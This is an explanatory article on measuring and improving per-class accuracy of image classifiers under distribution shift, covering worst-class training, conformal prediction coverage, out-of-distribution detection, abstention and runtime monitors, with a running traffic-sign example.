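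When the classes are equally common, the threshold shift is zero and both have an error rate of 2.3% after robust training. The theory therefore does not explain the results for the cat class in CIFAR-10, where every class is equally common. Hu and colleagues cite an earlier example that may fit the cat class better, in which adversarial training widens the gap between classes because one has more varied features than the other. They also show that imbalance has a different effect when extreme feature values are more common than in a normal distribution. The 50% error rate shows what can go wrong but is not a forecast for real networks.

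Robustness also needs to be measured separately for each class. *A Preliminary Study to Examining Per-Class Performance Bias via Robustness Distributions* (Bosman, Münz and colleagues, 2024) did this for three networks that classify handwritten digits. The researchers used a verifier, a program that can prove that no change of up to a given size to an image will alter its classification. They estimated the largest safe change for each correctly classified image by trying different sizes. This gives a distribution of those sizes for each class instead of a pass rate at one arbitrary size.

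How the networks compare depends heavily on how much each pixel can change. Two of them had proven accuracies of 94.8% and 93.9% when each pixel could change by up to 0.012, but 40.4% and 71.9% when the limit was 0.04. Bosman and colleagues also found that one network could be more robust than another on one digit but less robust on a different digit.

Bosman and colleagues measured how large a change to images of the digit 9 was needed to produce each wrong answer. These results correspond to a row of the confusion matrix. For a sign reader, they would distinguish reading "30" as "80" from reading it as "stop". The study is preliminary, and the group had only announced its work on traffic signs. They expect advanced networks may be too complex for verifiers that give complete answers. Snow on a sign is a much larger change than these proofs cover, so the proofs are not evidence about snow.

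### Training for the worst class

A developer can aim directly at the weakest class by giving it more weight in training. Jiang, Ban and Weng (2024), in *Understanding and Reducing the Class-Dependent Effects of Data Augmentation*, describe this as a game between two players. One player trains the network to maximize weighted accuracy, and the other moves weight towards the classes with low accuracy. After each round, a standard rule for the second player is

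new weight of class i = old weight × e^(−τ × accuracy of class i) / Z

Here τ sets how fast the weights change and Z makes them add up to 1. If the four road signs start with equal weights and τ is 1, the snow scores raise the weight of "30" from 25% to 33% and lower each of the others to 22% or 23%. Without a limit, the weight of the worst class can approach 100%. Jiang and colleagues found that training then failed to converge, because the other classes had too little influence on it until one of them became the worst. They therefore gave every class a minimum weight, and report better worst-class accuracy on six datasets with a limited effect on the average. The drop in average accuracy varies with the method and the data. Du and Wu's retraining raised accuracy on the lowest class by 10 points and lowered the mean by 1.4 points.

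Developers can also leave the training unchanged and select, from the many candidate networks it normally produces, the one with the best worst-class accuracy. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) studied this kind of selection while comparing 20 training methods on 12 datasets, with more than 10,000 trained models. It targeted worst-group accuracy, where a group is the examples of one class that share an attribute, such as a type of background. Developers often have no labels for these attributes.

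Selecting a model by worst-class accuracy requires no group labels. Across six datasets, this method gave a worst-group accuracy that was on average 1.8 points below that of the best possible choice. The average gap was 2.7 points when selecting by class-balanced accuracy and 15.0 points when selecting by overall accuracy. On one chest X-ray dataset, the gap was 0.4 points with worst-class accuracy and 30.9 points with overall accuracy.

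All six datasets have only two classes, and two of them contain text instead of images. With two classes, the lower score is usually computed from many examples. On ImageNet, the lowest score is noisy, so a developer who selected by it might mostly be choosing by chance. An average over the worst 5% or 10% of classes would be safer there, although Yang and colleagues' result does not directly support it.

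Yang and colleagues found that models with higher worst-group accuracy tended to have lower worst-case precision, which is the lowest precision of any class. The earlier two-class model with means of −2 and 2 shows one way this can happen. Suppose a developer moved the boundary from 0 to 1 to suit images whose feature value is higher by 1. If the boundary stays there when conditions return to normal, class A's error rate is 0.1% but class B's is 15.9%, and many images the classifier labels "A" are really B. A classifier selected for its accuracy on the worst class in snow could therefore fail on a different class in summer.

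The remedies also worked only for some kinds of shift. Retraining only the final layer on balanced data raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 points on datasets where the main problem was a spurious feature, and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance. The same retraining lowered worst-group accuracy by 0.4 points where the test data contained attributes absent from training. This last case most resembles a new site or unfamiliar weather, so balancing the training data is no substitute for collecting images from the new conditions.

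Pretraining on a larger and more varied dataset was more promising. Yang and colleagues found that worst-group accuracy rose consistently as they moved from ImageNet to two larger datasets. Today's pretrained models use far more data than most networks in these experiments, so they may have smaller weaknesses. But further training could still lower their accuracy on some classes.

### Pruning and repeated tests

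After training, a developer may prune a network by removing weights to make it smaller and faster, for example so that it fits on a car's computer. The developer may do this after the main tests and then check only that overall accuracy has barely changed.

That check can miss a large loss of accuracy on one class. If a test has equal numbers of images for 43 signs, a fall of 0.5 points in average accuracy could come entirely from a fall of 21.5 points on one sign. Research on pruning suggests that losses are uneven across classes. Balestriero and colleagues cite studies in which pruning increased bias against under-represented features. Kirichenko and colleagues cite a finding that the images pruning affects most are often mislabelled, show several objects, or require fine distinctions. Telling apart speed limit signs that differ by one digit requires a fine distinction.

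A gain in average robustness does not show that any particular class improved, and per-class results apply only to the version of the model tested. Developers therefore have to repeat the per-class tests, with the full confusion matrix, after each change, including new augmentation, adversarial training, reweighting and pruning.

Testing the old and new versions on the same photographs makes the comparison more sensitive, because only photographs whose result changed matter. Suppose pruning turns five correct readings of one sign into errors and corrects none. If gains and losses were equally likely, all five changes would be losses with a probability of 1 in 32, or about 3%. With 43 signs, one such result could easily be chance, so the developer should test that sign again on new photographs. Even if all 100 photographs of a sign give the same result as before, the 95% upper bound on the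 share of photographs of that sign whose result would change is 3.0%.

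## Predicting which classes will fail

Labelled photographs taken in low sun would show directly whether a traffic-sign classifier misreads "80" signs in that light. Without them, a developer has to use labelled source data or unlabelled target images to predict which classes will fail.

### Accuracy on the line

In many cases source accuracy predicts overall target accuracy well. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, tested more than 3,000 trained models, from nearest-neighbour methods to vision transformers, on source and target data. They transformed both accuracies with Φ⁻¹ and plotted one against the other. On most of the shifts they studied, the models lay close to a straight line:

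Φ⁻¹(target accuracy) ≈ a × Φ⁻¹(source accuracy) + b

For 219 ImageNet models tested on ImageNetV2, the line relating target accuracy to source accuracy accounted for 99.6% of the variation in transformed target accuracy. Changing a CIFAR-10 model's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line. A developer who has labelled target data can therefore fit the line with several models and use it to predict a new model's target accuracy from its source accuracy.

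Under some shifts, accuracy on the shifted data is not linearly related to source accuracy. On slides of breast cancer tissue from a new hospital, models with 95% source accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95%. The trend was also irregular for CIFAR-10 images with Gaussian noise.

Mania and Sra (2020), in *Why do classifier accuracies show linear trends under distribution shift?*, prove that two conditions together make models' target accuracy an approximately linear function of their source accuracy. The first is that a more accurate model gets right nearly all the images that a less accurate one does. In pairs drawn from 66 ImageNet models, the images that only the less accurate model got right were always less than 9% of the test set, and less than 5% for 76% of pairs. The second condition is that the shift doesn't greatly change how often each combination of right and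 wrong answers across models occurs. Without it, three models with source accuracies of 60%, 70% and 80% could score 50%, 90% and 90% on the target data.

These conditions allow a model to fail badly on single classes. Five percent of ImageNet's test images is equivalent to all the test images in 50 of its 1,000 classes, so a stronger model could in principle fail completely on 50 classes that a weaker one recognises.

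### Images on which better models do worse

Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line relating source to target accuracy for a whole test set can hide many images on which models with higher source accuracy do worse. Spurious features could cause this, because they help on source data and mislead on target data.

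Their method, OODSelect, starts from between 944 and 4,200 models for each image dataset, all trained on the same source data. It records which target images each model classifies correctly. It then searches for a subset of S images on which the models' accuracy has the lowest possible correlation with their source accuracy. There are too many subsets to try them all, so the program gives every image a weight between 0 and 1 and adjusts the weights to minimize

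correlation(source accuracy, weighted target accuracy) + λ × (S − sum of weights)²

The second term keeps the size of the selection close to S. Salaudeen and colleagues use 60% of the models to select the images, 20% to tune the search, and the other 20% to calculate the final correlation. For each dataset, the table shows the largest subset with a correlation of −0.3 or lower.

| Target data | Correlation, all images | Size of subset | Correlation in subset | Rank correlation in subset |
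|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays from a new hospital | 0.85 | 55,000 of 71,433 (77%) | −0.46 | −0.32 |
| Wildlife at a new camera | 0.89 | 1,500 of 6,122 (25%) | −0.40 | −0.54 |
| Objects from another photo collection | 0.95 | 800 of 2,656 (30%) | −0.33 | −0.43 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 4 | 0.99 | 35,000 of 129,838 (27%) | −0.54 | −0.28 |
| Tissue slides, hospital 5 | 0.80 | 60,000 of 146,722 (41%) | −0.62 | 0.28 |
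| Sketches of objects | 0.81 | 250 of 3,929 (6%) | −0.30 | 0.35 |

Salaudeen and colleagues report that such subsets sometimes contain over half of a test set. Among the image datasets, only the chest X-rays have subsets this large. In the last two rows, the rank correlation, which uses only the order of the models, is positive, so a few models with extreme scores may explain the negative correlation there.

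The negative correlations that the program found also appeared in held-out models. This is good evidence that they were not due to luck, because a chance correlation in one group of models would not carry over to another. For chest X-rays, a negative correlation remained, though weaker, when the models used for selection and testing had different types of architecture. Random subsets kept the positive correlation of the full set.

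The size of a subset can still exaggerate the problem, because the program can add images that every model gets right while barely affecting the correlation. Suppose a test set has 1,000 images, and every model gets 700 of them right. On another 200, a weaker model gets 120 right and a stronger one 180. On the last 100, the weaker model gets 40 right and the stronger one 10. The stronger model wins overall, by 890 to 860. If the program drops 150 of the 200 images on which the stronger model does better, and the weaker model gets 30 of the remaining 50 right and the stronger one 45, the weaker model wins by 770 to 755. The subset contains 85% of the test set, even though the stronger model does worse on only 10% of the test images.

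Wrong labels could produce the same pattern. If an X-ray with a visible disease is labeled "no finding", a better model is more likely to detect the disease and be marked wrong. Salaudeen and colleagues argue against this explanation by showing that correlations were mostly near zero on the images that models misclassified most often. But images that nearly every model gets wrong cannot separate good models from bad ones, so this result provides little evidence about wrong labels on images where the models disagree.

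Holding out images as well as models would be a stronger test. OODSelect makes this difficult because it returns a list of images without a rule for recognising similar ones. Salaudeen and colleagues tried to get descriptions of the selected images from language models, but the results were inconsistent. OODSelect also needs a label for every target image, so it cannot predict failures, only reveal hidden ones in data that is already labelled.

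The failures it finds may not follow class boundaries. "No finding" made up 39% of the selected X-rays and 38% of the full set, so the selection hardly favoured either of the two classes. Per-class accuracy could hide such a failure, just as overall accuracy does.

### Prediction sets and coverage

A classifier can return a list of candidate classes, called a prediction set, instead of a single answer. Coverage is the share of images whose prediction set contains the true class. Split-conformal prediction is a standard method for building sets that reach a chosen coverage, such as 90%.

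One common version scores each class by adding its probability to those of all more probable classes. Suppose a sign classifier assigns an image probabilities of 0.55 for "30", 0.35 for "80", 0.07 for "stop" and 0.03 for "give way". The scores are 0.55, 0.90, 0.97 and 1.00. The prediction set contains every class with a score at or below a threshold, so a threshold of 0.92 gives a set containing "30" and "80".

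To find the threshold, the developer calculates the score of the true class for n labelled source images and sorts these scores from lowest to highest. For 90% coverage, the threshold is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up. With 25,000 images, this is the 22,501st score.

The method guarantees coverage of at least 90% if the new images are exchangeable with the source images, meaning that their order carries no information. Distribution shift violates this assumption. Even without a shift, the guarantee applies only to the average over all images, so one class in ten could have no coverage if the others had 100%.

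### Classes with no coverage

*Does Marginal Coverage Guarantee Class-Conditional Safety for Zero-Shot VLMs Under Shift?* (Sharma and Dutta, 2026) measured coverage for each class with CLIP and two similar models, OpenCLIP and SigLIP. Sharma and Dutta set the thresholds on half of ImageNet's standard test images and applied them to ImageNet-Sketch, which has about 50 sketches for each of the same 1,000 classes.

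Overall coverage was about 0.86 for all three models, slightly below the target of 0.90. However, 10–12% of the classes had coverage below 0.70, and some had zero coverage. CLIP's prediction sets contained 27 classes on average, but they never included the correct class for images of its worst class.

The 0.70 figure is a chance floor from a simulation in which every class has a true coverage of 0.90. Only 2.5% of the simulated tests had any class below it. The observed average of 0.86 might be a fairer reference, but even then only about one class in 1,000 would fall below 0.70 by chance, compared with the 100 or more that Sharma and Dutta found. Their finding that 41–44% of classes fell below 0.90 is much less informative, because about 38% would do so by chance alone. On ImageNet-R, which contains renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, only 1–7% of classes fell below the floor.

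The classes with low coverage were mostly those that the models could not recognise in sketches. Across classes, the rank correlation between coverage and accuracy on the sketches was 0.68 to 0.72. The prediction set contained the true class 97–99% of the time when a model's top answer was right, and 65–75% of the time when it was wrong. In the failing classes, the models ranked the true class well below their top answer, with a median rank of between fifth and ninth.

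Source data were of little use for predicting which classes would fail. Sharma and Dutta used them to measure each class's coverage, accuracy, confidence and the probability given to the true class. The rank correlations between these four measures and coverage on the sketches were only 0.06 to 0.19.

### How much the weak correlation proves

These low figures concern target coverage, so they do not show that source accuracy fails to predict target accuracy. For CLIP, target coverage had a correlation of 0.70 with target accuracy and 0.14 with source accuracy. Any correlation r between source and target accuracy is mathematically compatible with these two figures if it lies within

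0.70 × 0.14 ± √((1 − 0.70²) × (1 − 0.14²))

This range is about −0.6 to 0.8, so a class's accuracy on photographs could still predict its accuracy on sketches well.

Noise also lowers the correlations, because setting the thresholds left only about 25 test images per class for the source scores. As an approximation,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(Rs × Rt)

where Rs and Rt are the shares of the variance in the source and target scores that reflect real differences between classes. If both shares are 80%, an observed correlation of 0.14 corresponds to a true one of 0.175.

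Noise could reduce a true correlation of 0.5 to the weak one observed only if it made up about 90% of the variance in the source scores. With 25 images per class, CLIP's source accuracies have a sampling standard deviation of about 9 points, so the real differences between classes would need a standard deviation of only about 3 points. This is implausible, because Shao and colleagues found ten classes on which CLIP had 0% accuracy. Noise therefore probably does little to weaken the correlation for accuracy, though it may matter more for source coverage, which is likely to vary less between classes.

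The correlation of about 0.7 has the opposite bias. Sharma and Dutta calculated target coverage and target accuracy from the same sketches, so a class with unusually hard sketches scores low on both, which raises the correlation. Their conclusion covers only the measures they tested, and they do not rule out that some combination of source measures would work better. The source confusion matrix is an obvious candidate, because classes that a model confuses on source data, such as cats and dogs in Benz and colleagues' work, may stay weak under a shift.

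### Repairs and the labels they need

Sharma and Dutta then tried to raise coverage for the failing classes. The table gives their results for CLIP on the sketches.

| Method | Target data used | Overall coverage | Worst-class coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold from source data | None | 0.86 | 0.00 | 26.7 |
| Separate source threshold for each class | None | 0.87 | 0.00 | 45.3 |
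| Source thresholds for groups of similar classes | None | 0.83 | 0.00 | 29.6 |
| Conf-OT | Unlabelled images | 0.90 | 0.00 | 27.9 |
| Separate target threshold for each class | Labelled images | 0.91 | 0.75 | 39.2 |

Setting a separate threshold for each class on source data raised the worst class's coverage on ordinary photographs from about 0.20 to more than 0.50. These thresholds did not transfer to sketches because the shift changed which classes needed high thresholds. The rank correlation between the source thresholds and those needed for sketches was only 0.09 to 0.20. Conf-OT adjusts the scores of source and target images together so that the overall mix of classes resembles the source data. It restored average coverage but did not improve coverage for the worst class.

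Raising the overall coverage target did not solve the problem either. With a target of 99.9%, CLIP's worst class had only 31% coverage, and the average prediction set contained 453 of the 1,000 classes. Abstaining on images with large sets improved coverage on the rest, but it leaves the hard images without an answer.

Only thresholds set from labelled sketches raised the worst class's coverage much. Sharma and Dutta point out that this coverage, 0.75, is still below 0.90. But even if all 1,000 classes had a true coverage of 0.90, the lowest measured coverage in a test with 50 images per class would usually be about 0.74, so the thresholds may have worked better than the 0.75 suggests.

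The method needs at least nine labelled images per class. With five, the threshold would be the sixth of five scores, which does not exist, so the method has to include every class in every prediction set. Coverage for the worst class was 0.41–0.46 with 10 labels per class and 0.50–0.55 with 15. Labelling 15 images per class requires 15,000 labels for ImageNet, but only 645 for a sign reader with 43 classes.

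Larger models were more accurate on the sketches, but the share of classes below the floor stayed at 10–13%. From the smallest to the largest version, accuracy rose from 48% to 61% for CLIP, from 56% to 67% for OpenCLIP and from 66% to 73% for SigLIP. Six models with different pretraining data had 10–15% of classes below the floor.

Larger models may recognise more classes than smaller ones even when their coverage is no higher. The method chooses each model's threshold to give 90% coverage on source data, so a better model mainly produces smaller sets instead of higher coverage. CLIP's average set shrank from 26.7 to 15.2 classes. The tested models date from 2021 to 2024, so newer ones may behave differently.

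The gap between average and worst-class coverage can also appear without any shift. On a dataset of 196 car models, CLIP's coverage on ordinary photographs was 0.90 overall but 0.18 for its worst class. Blurring the photographs raised the share of classes below the chance floor from 3% to 10%.

### The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix

An engineer may need to know which wrong class a classifier is likely to choose for images of a given class. *The Misclassification Likelihood Matrix* (Sikar, d'Avila Garcez and colleagues, 2024) proposes a table with a value for each pair of true class and wrong class, calculated from the probabilities the classifier assigns to all the classes.

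1. For each class, they average the outputs for all training images that the classifier labels correctly. They then refine these averages with k-means, an algorithm that repeatedly assigns each output to its nearest centre and recalculates the centres.
2. For each test image, they measure the straight-line distance from its output to the centre of every other class.
3. For each true class y and wrong class c, they keep the smallest of these distances, D(y, c), over all test images of class y.
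4. They take the reciprocal of each distance and divide it by the sum of the reciprocals in its row:

L(y, c) = (1/D(y, c)) / (sum over all wrong classes k of 1/D(y, k))

If the smallest distances from a class to three others are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the reciprocals are 10, 5 and 2.5. Dividing each by their sum gives 57%, 29% and 14% as the entries in the row.

Every row adds up to 100%, even for a class that the classifier never gets wrong, so these percentages are not probabilities of misclassification. Multiplying all the distances in a row by ten leaves its percentages unchanged, so the matrix cannot show which classes are weakest.

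Each value depends on a single image, so the values also don't show the share of each kind of error. In the original snow test, the sign reader misread 38 "30" signs as "80" and 2 as "stop". Suppose the output nearest the centre for "80" is 0.002 away from it, and the output nearest the centre for "stop" is 0.001 away. "Stop" would then be twice as likely as "80" according to the matrix, although "80" was 19 times as common.

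Sikar and colleagues tested the matrix on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Their small network classified 98.5% of the unaltered test images correctly. They then altered the images in 12 ways, such as blur, noise and simulated snow, at ten strengths each, giving 1,210,000 images including the originals. Average accuracy fell from 97.6% at the lowest strength to 48.8% at the highest.

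The matrix for the altered digits and the ordinary confusion matrix for the originals both showed that the network tends to read 7 as 2. But the matrix for the altered digits had no high value for reading 9 as 7, the most common error on the originals. Sikar and colleagues suggest that this matrix adds information where a confusion matrix has only zeros. This could help spot rare errors, but they do not show that its values there predict how often such errors occur.

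They also describe checking whether the same pairs stay likely as the changes get stronger, but do not report the results. They cite earlier work on CIFAR-10 in which misclassified images had outputs farther from the centres. That work supports using the distances as a warning sign but does not validate the matrix, which they test only on MNIST.

The method needs the true class of every test image, and a developer with those labels could just count the errors. To be useful for prediction, a matrix computed from labelled source images would have to rank the errors on shifted images better than the source confusion matrix does. This would be easy to test with the data Sikar and colleagues already had.

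### Estimates from unlabelled images

Other methods try to estimate accuracy from the classifier's probabilities on unlabelled target images. Per-class accuracy is a difficult target for them because it requires the number of images that truly belong to each class, which is unknown. One solution is to add up probabilities:

estimated accuracy for class i = (sum of i's probabilities over images labelled i) / (sum of i's probabilities over all images)

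The numerator estimates how many images of the class the classifier got right, and the denominator estimates how many images of the class there are. These estimates assume that the probabilities are calibrated on the target data, separately for each class. For example, among the images to which the classifier gives a 30% probability of being a "30" sign, 30% must be "30" signs.

Suppose a camera collects 200 photographs in snow, 100 of each speed limit. The classifier misreads 40 of the "30" signs as "80" and 3 of the "80" signs as "30". It therefore answers "30" 63 times and "80" 137 times. With calibrated probabilities, the formula gives the true accuracy of 60% for "30". If the classifier is overconfident and always gives its answer a probability of 95% and the other limit 5%, the estimate is

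(63 × 0.95) / (63 × 0.95 + 137 × 0.05) = 90%

The estimate for "80" is 98%, so the developer would see no serious problem with either sign.

A second method sets a confidence threshold for each possible answer. If 97% of the "80" answers on source data are right, the developer sets the threshold so that 97% of all "80" answers on source data exceed it. If only 75% of the "80" answers in snow exceed that threshold, the estimated precision of "80" in snow is 75%. This assumes that, after the shift, the share of answers above the threshold still equals the share that are right. The method estimates only precision because it groups images by the classifier's answer.

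A third method uses the source confusion matrix to work out how the class frequencies have changed. It assumes that the images within each class look the same as before, so it cannot detect a fall in per-class accuracy. Suppose the classifier reads 96% of "30" signs and 97% of "80" signs correctly in clear weather, and confuses them only with each other. If π is the share of "30" signs in the snow photographs, then

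0.96π + 0.03(1 − π) = 63/200, so π = 31%

Half the signs are "30" signs, and the classifier misreads 40% of them. The developer would wrongly conclude that there are fewer "30" signs than "80" signs and that the classifier still reads both well.

All three methods depend on their assumptions, because the same set of answers can come from very different error rates. A perfect classifier given 63 "30" signs and 137 "80" signs would produce the same number of each answer as this one.

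Such assumptions failed badly in an experiment by Sharma and Dutta, who treated each model's top answer on the sketches as the true label and used these labels to set a separate threshold for each class. Overall coverage fell to 0.61–0.71, and 36–57% of classes fell below the chance floor, compared with 10–12% for the single source threshold. They explain that the top answers were wrong for the classes whose thresholds most needed correcting.

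A small labelled sample from the target conditions avoids these assumptions. A developer could label 15 snow photographs of each of 43 types of sign and further test any type for which the classifier read 10 or fewer correctly. This rule would have about a 78% chance of flagging a type with a true accuracy of 60%, and about a 1.3% chance of flagging one with a true accuracy of 90%. The main difficulty would be finding 15 examples of the rarest signs in snow.

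## Objects outside the label set and checks during operation

Fifteen labelled snow photographs of each type of sign can reveal a weak class, but they all show signs in the classifier's label set. On the road, the camera also records advertisements, foreign signs and stickers on lorries.

### An object without a row

Per-class accuracy is undefined for an object outside the label set, because every label the classifier could give is wrong. A tester can still measure how often the classifier labels such an object instead of abstaining, and which class it names.

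Suppose the developers of the four-sign classifier add photographs of 40 different shop advertisements, each with a number in a red circle, to the original snow test. The classifier has no abstention rule, so it accepts all 40, reading 35 as "80" and 5 as "30". All four per-class accuracies stay the same. The precision of "80" falls from 72% to 57% (97 of 170), but this figure depends on how many advertisements the developers added. The acceptance rate and the classes assigned are more useful. The class matters because a car that reads an advertisement as "30" slows down without reason, while one that reads it as "80" may speed up in a shopping street.

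### Measuring detection

A detector of unfamiliar objects gives each image a score that should be higher for known classes, and accepts images that score above a threshold. The simplest score is the classifier's confidence, the probability it gives to its top answer. Researchers usually set the threshold so that the detector accepts 95% of images of known classes, and report the share of unfamiliar objects that it also accepts.

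Hodge and colleagues recommend that developers set targets for both rates in advance, rather than just asking for a robust detector. Like the coverage of prediction sets, the 95% is an average, so in a test with equal numbers of images of each of 43 signs, a detector could reach it while rejecting every image of two of them.

The test images can also be faulty, because some that are meant to show only unfamiliar objects contain classes from the label set. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), in *In or Out?*, inspected 400 random images from each of several collections that researchers use to test ImageNet classifiers on unfamiliar objects. Leaving out unclear cases, they found ImageNet classes in 59.5% of the images from Places, 57.0% from Species and 53.4% from SSB-easy. The lowest share was 2.5%, in a collection of plants. Some categories overlapped by definition, such as "hayfield" in Places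 and "hay" in ImageNet. Other overlaps were accidental, such as a zebra in a collection of striped textures.

This contamination penalises better classifiers. For a photograph of a flying fox with oranges in the background, a vision transformer correctly predicted "orange" with 53% confidence, but this counted as a false acceptance because it exceeded the 38% threshold. A weaker network predicted "squirrel monkey" with 21% confidence, which counted as a successful rejection. On Species, a detector that accepted 95% of the known objects and none of the unfamiliar ones would still have a measured false-acceptance rate of about 54%.

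### Which unfamiliar objects get through

Bitterwolf and colleagues then built a cleaner test set, NINCO (No ImageNet Class Objects), with 5,879 images of 64 types of object. They inspected every image by hand and removed any that might show an ImageNet class. They chose varied and difficult types, so the results for individual types are more informative than the average, which does not estimate how many unfamiliar objects a detector would miss in ordinary use.

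The best detector overall combined a vision transformer with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an image's representation is from the average of each class, relative to the spread of the training data. The table shows some of the objects it handled badly.

| Unfamiliar object | Accepted | Most common confusion |
|---|---|---|
| Galápagos fur seal | 98% | Sea lion |
| Cat-faced spider | 91% | Barn spider |
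| Donut | 84% | Bagel |
| Chicken quesadilla | 73% | Burrito |
| Spaghetti bolognese | 69% | Carbonara |

The average type has 92 images, which is enough to estimate an acceptance rate of 84% to within 10 points either way. The photographs often contained enough information to tell the objects apart. A transformer trained on a larger version of ImageNet, which has a class for fur seals, recognised 92% of the fur seals and mistook 6% for sea lions. Developers who expect a particular unfamiliar object may therefore get better results by adding it to the label set than by relying on a detector. A sign reader could have a class for advertisements, although training on shop advertisements might not teach it to recognise stickers on lorries.

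Bitterwolf and colleagues also tested simple synthetic images, including solid black, white and grey ones, which a faulty or covered camera could produce. A detector that used only the classifier's confidence accepted none of these with either network. The Mahalanobis detector accepted none with the vision transformer but all of them with ConvNeXt, so a developer who changes the classifier has to test the detector again. The networks date from 2023 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

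### Abstention by class

A system can also abstain on known objects when its answer is likely to be wrong. Suppose the developers add a confidence threshold to the sign reader and repeat the original snow test, without the advertisements.

| True sign | Before: right / wrong | After: right / wrong / refused | Error among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | 99 / 1 | 97 / 0 / 3 | 0% |
| Give way | 96 / 4 | 92 / 1 / 7 | 1% |
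| Limit 30 | 60 / 40 | 15 / 5 / 80 | 25% |
| Limit 80 | 97 / 3 | 93 / 1 / 6 | 1% |
| **All** | 352 / 48 | 297 / 7 / 96 | 2.3% |

Overall error among accepted images falls from 12% to 2.3%, but the system now refuses 80% of "30" signs and misreads a quarter of those it accepts. On a route where only 2% of signs are "30" signs and the other three classes are equally common, the overall refusal rate would be about 7% and the error rate below 1%, so the problem would barely show in the averages. Real systems can also refuse one class far more than others, as Padmanaban and Feng's vehicle classifier did with minivans at new sites.

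A report needs both the error rate among accepted images and the refusal rate for each class. If the system refused 99 of the 100 "30" signs and read the last one correctly, its error rate on accepted "30" signs would be 0%, but it would be useless for that sign. Refusals also shrink the sample. The system refuses "30" signs most often, which leaves the least evidence about its remaining errors on that class. The 25% error rate for "30" comes from 20 images and has an exact 95% interval from 9% to 49%.

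Whether a refusal is safe depends on what the car does next. If the car keeps driving at 80 after the classifier refuses to label a "30" sign, the refusal is as dangerous as reading the sign as "80". Slowing down or consulting a stored map would be safer.

The abstention rule's miss rate is the share of the classifier's wrong answers that the rule accepts, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right answers that it rejects. For "30" signs, the miss rate is 5 in 40 (12.5%) and the false-alarm rate is 45 in 60 (75%).

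### A monitor for traffic signs

A separate monitor can check whether new images resemble the training data. SafeML is a family of methods that make this comparison statistically while the system runs. Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance*, applied it to a simulated platoon, a line of automated vehicles following one with a human driver. They trained a small network on a German dataset of more than 50,000 images of 43 types of traffic sign. For each sign the network reads, the monitor works as follows:

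1. It compares the image's pixel values with those of training images of the class the network has just named, separately for red, green and blue.
2. It calculates the Wasserstein distance, which is the average amount by which the values in one set would have to change to match the other.
3. It resamples the data many times to estimate how often chance would produce a distance at least this large.
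4. If this probability is 1% or less for any of the three colours, it flags the reading as unreliable.

A Bayesian network, which models how the probabilities of linked events depend on each other, combines the flag with the vehicle's speed, its distance from the next vehicle and its sensor quality. It outputs probabilities for six states, from "fully safe" to "critical ML failure". When the vehicle was below the speed limit reported by the sign reader, the critical state had a probability of 54% with a flag and 4% without one. The flag alone could therefore make the vehicle ignore the sign reader and fall back to a simpler cruise control, so the safety model depends heavily on the flag being correct.

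Arshadizadeh and colleagues report ten readings with the monitor in use. It flagged all six misclassified signs and two of the four correct readings. Going by the dataset's usual class numbers, one of the misclassified signs was a "30" read as "80". They describe one of the two unflagged readings as a misclassification that the monitor missed, but their table gives the same true and predicted class for it.

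Catching six errors out of six is compatible with a miss rate of up to 39%, and two false alarms in four are compatible with a rate from 7% to 93%. These ranges assume a random sample, but the researchers concentrated on misclassified images. The test shows that the components can work together, but it provides little evidence of how often the monitor would fail on a road.

The monitor can also be expected to miss some errors, because it compares the mix of pixel values and ignores their arrangement. In the same light, a "30" sign and an "80" sign have nearly the same mix. The misclassified sign that Arshadizadeh and colleagues show was very dark and partly hidden, so the monitor may have reacted to the darkness rather than to the wrong digit. If so, it would also flag correct readings in the dark and miss errors in good light. The researchers consider false alarms acceptable because the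 fallback is not disruptive, but if the monitor flagged half of all correct readings, the platoon would get little benefit from reading signs.

### Confident errors

An abstention rule based on confidence cannot catch errors that the classifier makes with high confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) presents CANARY, a method for finding some of these errors. It uses the network's representation of the image, which contains information that the confidence score leaves out.

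CANARY first removes the 512 directions in which the representations of correctly classified training images vary most, because these mainly reflect the differences between classes that confidence already measures. It then compares the remainder with those of correctly classified training images of the predicted class, and records the distance to the 100th nearest. Finally, it converts the confidence and this distance into scores c and d between 0 and 1, where a low value is unusual for a correct answer, and combines them:

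score = w × ln(c) + (1 − w) × ln(d)

With w = 0.8, a confident answer on an unusual image (c = 0.9, d = 0.01) scores −1.01. A less confident answer on a typical image (c = 0.4, d = 0.6) scores −0.84. The system would therefore refuse the confident answer first.

Shin and Kim chose w using only ordinary ImageNet images, so the shifted images were a fair test of unfamiliar conditions. They tested five networks on 77 shifts, giving 385 combinations. In 382 of these, CANARY ranked right answers above wrong ones at least as well as plain confidence did, on a measure that corrects for differences in accuracy. It did negligibly worse in the other three. However, 375 of the combinations used corrupted versions of the same ImageNet images, so the results are far from independent.

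Most of the gains were small. The AUROC, a common measure of ranking, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing gives 0.5. On ObjectNet, CANARY raised the AUROC from 0.802 to 0.820 for one network and left it at 0.822 for another. On ImageNet-A, a set of natural photographs that are especially hard for classifiers, the AUROC of ResNet-50 rose only from 0.554 to 0.556, which is barely better than guessing.

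These results are averages over all classes. Shin and Kim also report that classes whose training images had more varied remainders had higher error rates on ordinary test images, with rank correlations of 0.44 to 0.64. This correlation may help identify weak classes, but it does not show whether CANARY catches their errors after a shift. Shin and Kim acknowledge that CANARY cannot detect an error when the image looks typical of the wrong class, such as a "30" sign on which snow has made the 3 look just like an 8.

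### Whether a monitor can cover untested shifts

A developer might argue that nobody can test every kind of weather, but that this is acceptable because a monitor will notice when the classifier becomes unreliable. The argument has some force, since even an imperfect monitor can prevent accidents. But its strength depends on how many errors remain:

rate of undetected errors = classifier's error rate × monitor's miss rate

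Both rates must refer to the same class and the same shift. For "30" signs in the snow test, the result is 40% × 12.5%, or 5%. Under an untested shift, both rates are unknown, so using the monitor in a safety argument means assuming how well the monitor performs instead of how well the classifier performs.

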